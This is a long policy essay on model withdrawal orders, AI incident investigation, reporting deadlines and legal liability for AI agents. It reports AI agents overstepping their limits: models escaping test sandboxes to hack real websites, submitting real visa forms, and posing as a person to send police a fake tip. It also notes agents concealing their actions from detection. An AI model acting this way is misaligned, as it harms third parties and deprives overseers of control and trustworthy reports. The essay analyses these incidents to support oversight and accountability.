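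Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms. When a request is flagged, an older model answers instead, and after the change this happened more often during routine coding and debugging.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power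 for joint research.

None of this shows another developer how to avoid the same order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Maldonado's main criticism in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* is that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had ended it. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals were using Fable when it went offline. Careful buyers will now pay for backup systems or hesitate to use the most capable American models for critical work.

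Kessler defended the approach at the hearing. S&P Global reports that Kessler expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Kessler also said companies now knew that the bureau could limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. President Trump had set up that process by executive order on 2 June. Knowing this may well make developers cooperate, but they still have to guess what officials will accept.

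Anthropic has since proposed part of a standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first. But the scale measures deliberate misuse, so it would not help a regulator judge an agent that exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved.

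### Who can order a withdrawal

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get the item. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

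The law fits badly in several ways. A customer who uses Fable over the internet never receives the model's weights, and Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export control. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests members thought the existing law did not cover it. A provision about specific countries is also a weak basis for a ban on every foreigner. Rozenshtein still considers the government's authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the order set aside.

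Export law has another weakness for the kind of harm in the example case, because it controls who receives a technology and not whether the technology is safe. If the developer could prove that all 500 clients and their staff were American, an export order would leave the faulty agent running at every one of them.

The European Union has a more direct power under Article 93 of its AI Act. The European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the provider, and for the most capable models it can make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these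 powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

In the United States, Congress has considered several new powers:

| Proposal | Who decides | What justifies an order | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Still under negotiation | Talks at a standstill in late September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee |
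| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A model the government deems too dangerous | Unveiled in the House in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above fixed thresholds | Circulated to lawmakers; Anthropic promised a partial rewrite in October 2026 |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the Senate draft. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the draft might let the government block models it considers unsafe, and might also include a duty of care for developers and government testing of their products. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not published any text. Two weeks later, Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall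 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Rozen also reported that Trump considers existing powers adequate, so it is doubtful that he would sign a bill.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) summarises its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report imminent risks to the Commerce Department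 within 72 hours, but the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. No other agency or official could suspend one.

The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The draft would also require the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft would not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would also keep state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. After the criticism, Anthropic said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise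 it.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, more than 50 people or $1 billion, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk. It also gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model directly, so the two proposals differ mainly in who has to go to court. A company that has just lost two models because of a private letter has good reason to want a judge involved first, but the model would keep running while the case is in court.

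The example case fits these thresholds poorly. Its three deaths are far below the threshold of 50. The $4 billion loss is well above $1 billion, but PolicyRisk describes the FRONTIER Act's figure as property damage, so much of the clients' loss might not count. At $8 million per client, the loss reaches $1 billion only after the agent has failed at 125 organisations. The government could act sooner if it could show that the fault was about to spread, but early on it might have only a handful of incidents as evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, it would also have to argue that an agent exceeding a client's instructions had escaped its developer's control.

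### How much evidence and how much notice

A low threshold for action stops more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a full shutdown costs users of the agent in the example case a total of $10 million a day. A shutdown as long as Fable's would cost them $190 million, or just under 5% of the $4 billion loss. If the shutdown would prevent the whole loss, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of the loss is above about 5%. A restriction that works equally well at a tenth of the cost is worth ordering whenever that chance is above about half a percent.

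So the evidence required should depend on how severe the measure is. A few credible reports can justify suspending an agent's ability to make payments for a week, but an indefinite worldwide shutdown needs much more evidence. Maldonado argues for such graded steps and points out that the Fable settlement used one, when Mythos returned to a limited group. The calculation leaves out the danger that officials will use a low threshold against companies they dislike. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei, who supports a government power to block dangerous models, has asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

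Giving developers notice raises a similar problem. Maldonado wants them to have written notice, a chance to respond, time for repairs and a right of appeal. This works well for a flaw nobody has exploited yet. But if the agent in the example case is failing at 50 new clients a day, each day of delay costs $400 million, and a ten-day notice period would let it reach all 500. EU law normally gives a provider at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases.

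In emergencies, it is better to let the government act first and require it to justify the order soon afterwards. US courts already do this with temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable by 26 June or let the order lapse.

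### Open weights

All these powers depend on somebody being able to switch the model off, and nobody can switch off downloaded copies of published weights. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. A built-in off switch would not help much, because whoever controls the machine can remove it. Websites can stop offering the file and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which slows its spread but does not remove existing copies. Maldonado concludes that any required evaluation of such a model should take place before its weights are published.

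Maldonado would also require the government to show, before it restricts a model, that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same capability. This is sensible when the worry is misuse, because an attacker can switch to another model. It makes less sense for accidents. If an agent is corrupting hospital records, withdrawing it protects the hospitals that use it, even if other faulty agents remain in use elsewhere.

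### Precaution and penalty

A government can withdraw a system to prevent harm or to punish the developer. A precautionary withdrawal needs evidence of danger but no finding of fault, and it should end when the danger does. A penalty requires proof that the developer did something wrong, and its size should depend on how serious the wrongdoing was.

The administration mixed the two in June. Sacks said the government wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, which describes a precaution. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official attributed the controls to Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the export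 order. Some observers therefore saw the order as retaliation, whatever its motive.

Treating withdrawal as punishment makes safety worse. A developer that expects punishment has a reason to hide problems, and Maldonado warns that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if doing so leads to a recall. Punitive withdrawal also hurts customers, who lose a service because officials are angry with its supplier. And a regulator that sees withdrawal as punishment may let the system return once it is satisfied with the company's apology, whether or not the system is safe.

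A withdrawal order should therefore identify the danger and the evidence needed to lift the order, and leave blame to a separate proceeding. Fines can still enforce the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Rep. Lieu's office. A developer that complied at once would owe nothing under that provision.

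### Conditions for return

Suppose that the regulator has shut down the agent in the example case at all its clients. It could require the following before letting the agent return:

1. The developer has given investigators a sealed copy of the model and its settings, with the logs from all 500 clients.
2. The developer can make the old version exceed its instructions in tests, often enough to tell whether a repair works. Because an agent's choices vary, this may take thousands of runs.
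3. The developer has taken the precaution that it previously skipped. Nobody can confirm by waiting that the yearly chance of such an event has fallen to 0.4%, since that means one event in 250 years on average. The regulator has to rely on things it can measure, such as how often the repaired agent oversteps in trials.
4. Testers whom the developer did not choose have tried to bring the fault back, and have looked for new faults that the repair may have caused.
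5. The agent asks a person at the client before it does anything irreversible. The regulator can relax this later if the agent performs well.
6. Every client knows what went wrong, has someone on duty who can stop the agent, and has practised working without it.
7. The agent returns to a few clients first. A failure at 25 clients would cost about $200 million, and the most the developer can pay covers 125 clients. The other 375 should wait until somebody has agreed to cover the rest of a possible loss.
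8. The regulator publishes the conditions, the evidence that the developer met them, and the events that would lead to another withdrawal.

Fable's return met some of these conditions but not the last one. Anthropic made a repair, government researchers tested it, and Mythos went to a limited group first.

The developer may be unable to meet the second condition if the agent's failures are too rare or depend on circumstances that no longer exist. The regulator then has to choose between keeping the agent out of service indefinitely and letting it return with less power to do damage. A restricted return is often reasonable for an agent that can only read records and draft changes for a person to approve. It may not be reasonable for an agent that must act alone to be useful, such as one that responds to cyberattacks at night, and in that case its clients will need a different product.

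## Finding out what happened

A regulator deciding whether to let an agent return to service needs to know why it failed, and so does a court deciding who was at fault. Developers faced this question repeatedly in 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

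### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic asked one of its models to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It applied for one visa in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. A department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised the department's systems (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026).

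In July, Anthropic ran another test in which a model interacted with randomly selected websites, including one that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model posed as someone who might know about a case and submitted an invented tip. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

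Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It does not name the organisations, partly because they asked Anthropic not to. "Minimal" is a fair description of visa forms that nobody processed, but less obviously of the false police tip. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and for more than two months nobody had told the police that this one was false. After these cases, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

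Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the ones it disclosed on 30 July, when it said that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. In one of those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude could not reach the fictional target, so it used its internet access to find the real site and broke into that.

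OpenAI had a similar incident the same month, when models it was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing models without the safeguards they add before release. Johnson reports that critics think the two companies rely too heavily on a few small research organisations to respond to such incidents, and ask why they don't work with established incident-response firms.

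### Separating the possible causes

In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divides AI failures into intentional ones, such as poisoned training data, and unintentional ones, such as user error and unauthorised decisions. Investigators need finer distinctions because each cause requires a different repair, and a different party may be responsible for it.

| Cause | What investigators would expect to find |
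|---|---|
| The model's own uninstructed act | The agent went beyond its instructions, and nothing it read told it to |
| Misuse | The user asked for the harm, perhaps in disguised terms |
| Outside manipulation | The agent changed course after reading planted text, or someone had tampered with the model |
| Bad instructions | The agent did something that its instructions allowed or even required |
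| Fault in the surrounding software | The agent's actions would have been harmless if its tools, permissions or network had worked as intended |

Real incidents often have several causes. In the July tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. That is right about how Claude got onto the internet, but it does not fully explain what Claude did there. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A careful human tester who could not find the target would probably have asked before attacking a different one.

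The visa form incident also had two causes. The practice page failed because of a software fault, and the model then took a step nobody had asked for. Repairing the page would have prevented those 20 applications, but the model might do the same thing the next time a page failed to load.

### From the logs to the cause

Once the developer has stopped routine deletion and sealed a copy of the model, investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. They need its instructions and permissions, everything it read, every command it issued and every response it got. The developer, the client and the victim usually each hold part of this evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency, lists evidence collection and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as matters that still need work.

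Investigators need logs stored where the agent cannot change them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and also acted to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Records from the victim's servers are a useful check because the agent may have had no access to them. Potential victims can also plant decoys, such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when used. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that the defenders in one intrusion by an AI agent said they should have had decoys in place.

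Investigators sometimes have to find an incident before they can reconstruct it. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. People cannot read that many, so companies use other AI systems to look for suspicious behaviour. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models during tests. If the monitoring system misses a kind of misbehaviour, nobody investigates it.

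With a complete log, investigators can look for the first step where the agent departed from its instructions and see what it had read just before. They can then load the sealed model, give it the same inputs up to that point, and let it continue. By changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of an instruction or the contents of a web page, they can see what makes the agent go wrong more or less often. If the misbehaviour disappears when they remove a sentence that a stranger hid on the page, they have good evidence of outside manipulation.

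Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. SecurityWeek describes how Anthropic used this reasoning to investigate a fourth hacking case. The model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1%. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it consistently answered that it had believed its actions were authorised. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the other three.

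A model's recorded reasoning is helpful evidence, but investigators should not treat it as a full account of why the model acted, because it can leave out something that influenced the model. The model's answers to later questions are even weaker evidence, because a model in a new session usually has no memory of the event. It reads the record and produces a plausible explanation, much as an outsider would.

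### Why a rerun can mislead

Unlike MCAS, an agent may not fail again under the same conditions, because a language model writes its output piece by piece and normally chooses each piece partly at random. Each piece affects those that follow, so two runs from the same starting point can end very differently. A developer that recorded the random numbers can sometimes reproduce the original choices by running the model on identical hardware and software, but this repeats the event without explaining it.

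Investigators can learn almost nothing from a single rerun in which the agent behaves well. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, 1,000 reruns would miss it 37% of the time. Investigators would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and many more to learn what affects it.

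Suppose investigators run an agent 10,000 times with its original, vague instructions and it oversteps 200 times. With clearer instructions, it oversteps only 20 times. The vague wording then accounts for about 180 of the 200 failures. But nobody can tell whether the failure that hurt a particular person would have happened even with the clearer instructions.

These proportions can also add up to more than 100%, so they aren't shares of the blame. The vague wording accounts for nine in ten failures. If closing the agent's internet connection would have prevented every failure, the open connection accounts for all of them, and the total is 190% because most of the failures needed both.

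Reruns are also incomplete. Investigators can replay the web pages the agent saw, but if it takes a different path, they have to invent the pages it would have found. The model may then recognise the reconstruction as a test.

The example case would be easier to investigate than a plane crash in one respect, because investigators could compare 500 failures. If all 500 clients had installed the same update and unaffected clients had not, investigators would suspect the update first. If the failures occurred only at clients that had let the agent change records without approval, they would start with the permissions. They could then use reruns to test a specific explanation.

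A developer that cannot find out what happened may have to shut down more than necessary. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that ordinary incident procedures are inadequate for decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It says organisations may then suspend the whole system because they cannot tell how far the incident extends.

### Control incidents and near-misses

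On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards set by their operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, but an agent could cause a control incident without breaking into any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

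A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An agent's blocked attempt to reach the open internet would normally qualify. Near-misses are valuable because they are likely to be more common than serious harms and nobody has yet been hurt.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies do not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense once an investigation is finished but is hard to apply on the first day, when the developer may not know whether an attacker was involved. A duty to report only control incidents would let a developer wait until it had ruled out an attack. Any such duty should therefore also cover serious events whose cause is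 still unknown.

The definition also does not settle who was at fault. The agencies include cases in which an agent exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, so the July break-ins could count as control incidents even though a human mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare.** Give agents only the access they need, and limit their internet connections to an approved list where possible. Assume that they will often find and exploit weaknesses. Build a way to stop them quickly, practise using it, and give outsiders a way to report incidents.
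- **Detect.** Watch for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitoring systems themselves.
- **Respond.** Keep logs that nobody can quietly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover.** Verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work. Senior executives should know the risks when they decide whether to pause or restart a project.
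- **Report.** Work with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Limiting connections to an approved list could have prevented the July break-ins, if somebody had configured the list correctly. A channel for outsiders to contact the developer would have helped less in Philadelphia, because the tip seemed to come from a person and the police had no reason to contact Anthropic. When an agent is mistaken for a human, often only the developer can discover what it has done.

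### When the reporting clock starts

The visa forms changed the government's tone. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force was demanding disclosure from every AI company. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, half-hearted repairs or "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

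Deadlines for reporting an incident usually run from the day a company discovers it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours from when they reasonably believe that a serious cyber incident has occurred. This requirement is not yet in force because the rule to implement it was awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

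A deadline of this kind would have done little for the Philadelphia police, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and the deadline would have started only then. Counting from discovery also rewards developers for not looking, since they don't have to report incidents they never find. Reporting rules for AI agents therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a deadline. Each report should give the dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice to the people affected.

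In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to public purposes. For AI incidents, those purposes call for different reports. The government needs a short warning within hours to stop harm that is still spreading, even if parts of the warning turn out to be wrong. Other developers need a careful explanation, which may take months, to prevent the next incident. A victim who wants compensation needs evidence that will stand up in court. One report cannot easily do all of this, so a developer should send the warning first and the analysis later.

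### Candour and blame

A good incident report contains the information a claimant's lawyer wants. Hoefer points out that it may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. In the example case, an honest report would include the fact that the developer knew of a precaution and had not taken it. The company's lawyers would have good reason to leave that out, and other developers would then learn less from the incident.

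This is the main argument for protecting reports and the reason aviation keeps safety investigations separate from blame. It applies most strongly to near-misses, because people outside the company may not know one happened and the developer can avoid trouble by staying silent. Hoefer notes that GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Business groups make a similar case for a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. They asked Congress in November 2026 to renew it for ten years, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

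The argument against protection is that victims of an AI agent have few other sources of evidence. A plane crash leaves wreckage, and often witnesses. After an AI incident, most of the evidence may be on the developer's own servers, and if the developer can legally withhold it by attaching it to a report, the victims may be unable to prove anything. Protection can also prevent a court from learning that a company had already reported the same near-miss ten times, which would make it look much more careless than a company that had never seen the problem.

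Fear of liability does not stop every developer from disclosing incidents. Anthropic published its October cases although it was offered no new protection. But it chose how much detail to give, and most of the incidents did little damage. A developer facing a $4 billion loss would have a much stronger reason to say as little as possible.

Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that the task force changed its approach on 12 November, a month after its warning, when its officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They said existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Eastland's source is an unnamed official, because the meeting was not public.

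### Shielding the report or the company

A law can protect a report without protecting the company that wrote it. Nobody can then use the report against the company in court, but a victim can still prove the same facts from logs, emails and testimony. A law that protects the company itself limits what the company owes or the penalties it faces, however strong the evidence is.

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), nobody may use an incident report, or a document created solely to prepare that report, as evidence in a lawsuit. Claimants can still demand every other document. The law bars only lawsuits based on the act of reporting, so a company that was careless before the incident remains liable for it.

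Without such a rule, companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation and then argue that the findings are confidential legal work, though courts do not always agree. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers a consultant's report on its data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Companies that fear this may ask their investigators to put less in writing, which is bad for safety and for victims.

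The task force's November advice comes closer to protecting the company, though only from federal agencies. If an agency decides not to impose a fine, people can still sue under state law, as the families in the example case could. The public account does not make clear whether a company must report promptly to benefit. If it doesn't have to, the policy removes a penalty and gets nothing in return. A better version would protect only companies that reported on time, and would exclude those that misled the government or kept running an agent they knew to be dangerous.

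The strongest case is for protecting the analysis but not the underlying facts. In the example case, the developer's root-cause report would stay out of court, but the families could still obtain the logs and any email in which an engineer had recommended the missing precaution. They would also need an expert to rerun the sealed model and a court order giving that expert access.

Few families could afford thousands of reruns, and 500 clients would waste money by each paying for the same work. A public investigator could do the work once and publish the factual findings, as the NTSB does after a crash.

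## Who can be held responsible: the AI, its developer, the deployer or the user

We can know what an agent did and what triggered it without knowing who is responsible. A company that faces a large claim may be tempted to blame the AI, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. Some philosophers and lawyers take a version of this idea seriously because they think an AI can do harm for which no human is to blame.

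### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which dealt with machines that learn. The argument, in the fuller form that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives it, runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the user of a learning machine can predict everything it will do.
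3. So neither of them is responsible for what they could not predict.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it has no legal personality and no guilty mind.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or live with the gap, and did not think it would give them up.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar result in *Killer Robots* (2007) by ruling out each candidate in turn. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the aircraft could choose badly. The commander did not choose it either, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Blaming the aircraft is pointless because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for wrongful deaths,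 and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but is plainly responsible for the bite. A developer that releases an agent it knows will sometimes go too far is in much the same position. In the example case, there is no gap in responsibility, because the developer knew of a precaution and did not take it.

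Even when everyone took proper care, an AI can cause harm for which no one is responsible. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that what matters then is whether the risk was fair to the people exposed to it. If it was, the lack of a culprit is no more mysterious than when a well-built bridge fails in an extraordinary storm.

The law can also make people pay for harm without blaming them. Employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even when they hired carefully. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object or an animal causes harm, modern law either traces the harm back to a person or treats it as an "act of god". A legislature could choose to trace an AI agent's acts back to its developer or deployer. This would close the gap in compensation, but not entirely the gap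 in blame. John Danaher (2016) called the remaining problem a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it.

The accountability gap is most serious in criminal law, where a conviction usually requires intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main US hacking law requires it. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That may be true of an agent that hacks a booking system on its own initiative. A customer who lost a class booking as a result might still have a civil claim, which doesn't always require intent.

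### Giving the AI legal standing

Several proposals would address the gap by letting the law treat the AI as a person, or at least as something that can break the law. In judging them, it helps to ask what the AI could pay with and whether blaming it would shield the people behind it.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for repairing any damage they caused. But a robot could pay compensation only if someone gave it money. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, both of which can pay victims without making the robot a legal person.

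A worse problem is that developers could use an AI's legal personality to shield themselves from liability. A developer could give each agent its own legal personality and $10,000, then tell the victim of an $8 million loss to sue the agent. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this danger in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries in the same way, and courts only occasionally make the parent company pay. More than 150 experts opposed the Parliament's idea in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

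Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered criminal punishment of AI in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focusing on crimes that prosecutors cannot trace to any human's guilty conduct. Convicting the AI might express society's condemnation to the victims, and destroying or restricting a valuable system might deter developers and owners. But the loss would fall on the owner, and a fine on the owner would have the same effect without requiring a court to find a guilty mind in software. Abbott and Sarch concluded that modest changes to human criminal law, with somewhat wider civil liability, would work better. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also rejects punishing the AI as impractical.

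Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) gives the best answer to how an AI could pay damages. It proposes letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with preventing conflict between humans and AIs with different goals. They argue that AIs would have more to lose by fighting if they could own property and profit from trade. An AI with its own earnings could also pay damages, but it would need large savings to cover even one client's loss in the example case, and its developer would have to remain liable for whatever it couldn't pay.

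Letting AIs own property would also require courts to decide which AI owns what. *How to Count AIs* points out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances based on more than one model. Courts know how to deal with people who hide assets, but an AI could move assets to a copy of itself. If an agent owed $8 million and a fresh copy held the money, a court would have to decide whether the copy was the same debtor.

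A more modest idea is to give AI agents legal duties without any rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends this mainly by arguing that courts have trouble deciding whether an act was illegal if the actor has no legal status. Such an agent couldn't own or pay anything, so a person or company would still have to answer for its violations. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would do without the special status. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they argue that a court can decide whose conduct an AI's acts legally count as without deciding whether the AI is a person. This seems the better approach for compensation, since it leads directly to someone who can pay.

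Alexander and colleagues warn that people debating personhood often confuse two kinds of legal person. A fictional person, such as a corporation, is created by law and organises rights and duties among humans. A natural person exists independently of the law, which recognises that person by granting a legal identity. This identity automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

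An AI with the status of a corporation would still have humans behind it, and the law could require them to fund it adequately. An AI with a legal identity, however, could hardly be anyone's property, so the argument that owners should pay for harm caused by what they own would no longer apply. A regulator might also have to hold a hearing before switching it off, which would prevent a fast precautionary shutdown in an emergency. Alexander and colleagues think that some future AIs may deserve recognition as natural persons, but that the law may be able to handle today's liability cases by treating AI as an object.

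### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants cannot use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company in Air Canada's position could not avoid liability in California by treating its chatbot as a separate actor.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle whether the developer, deployer or user is liable. It makes no one automatically liable, and a victim still has to prove every other part of the claim. Defendants keep their other defences and can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, a developer can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, which often amounts to much the same argument as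 saying that the agent acted by itself.

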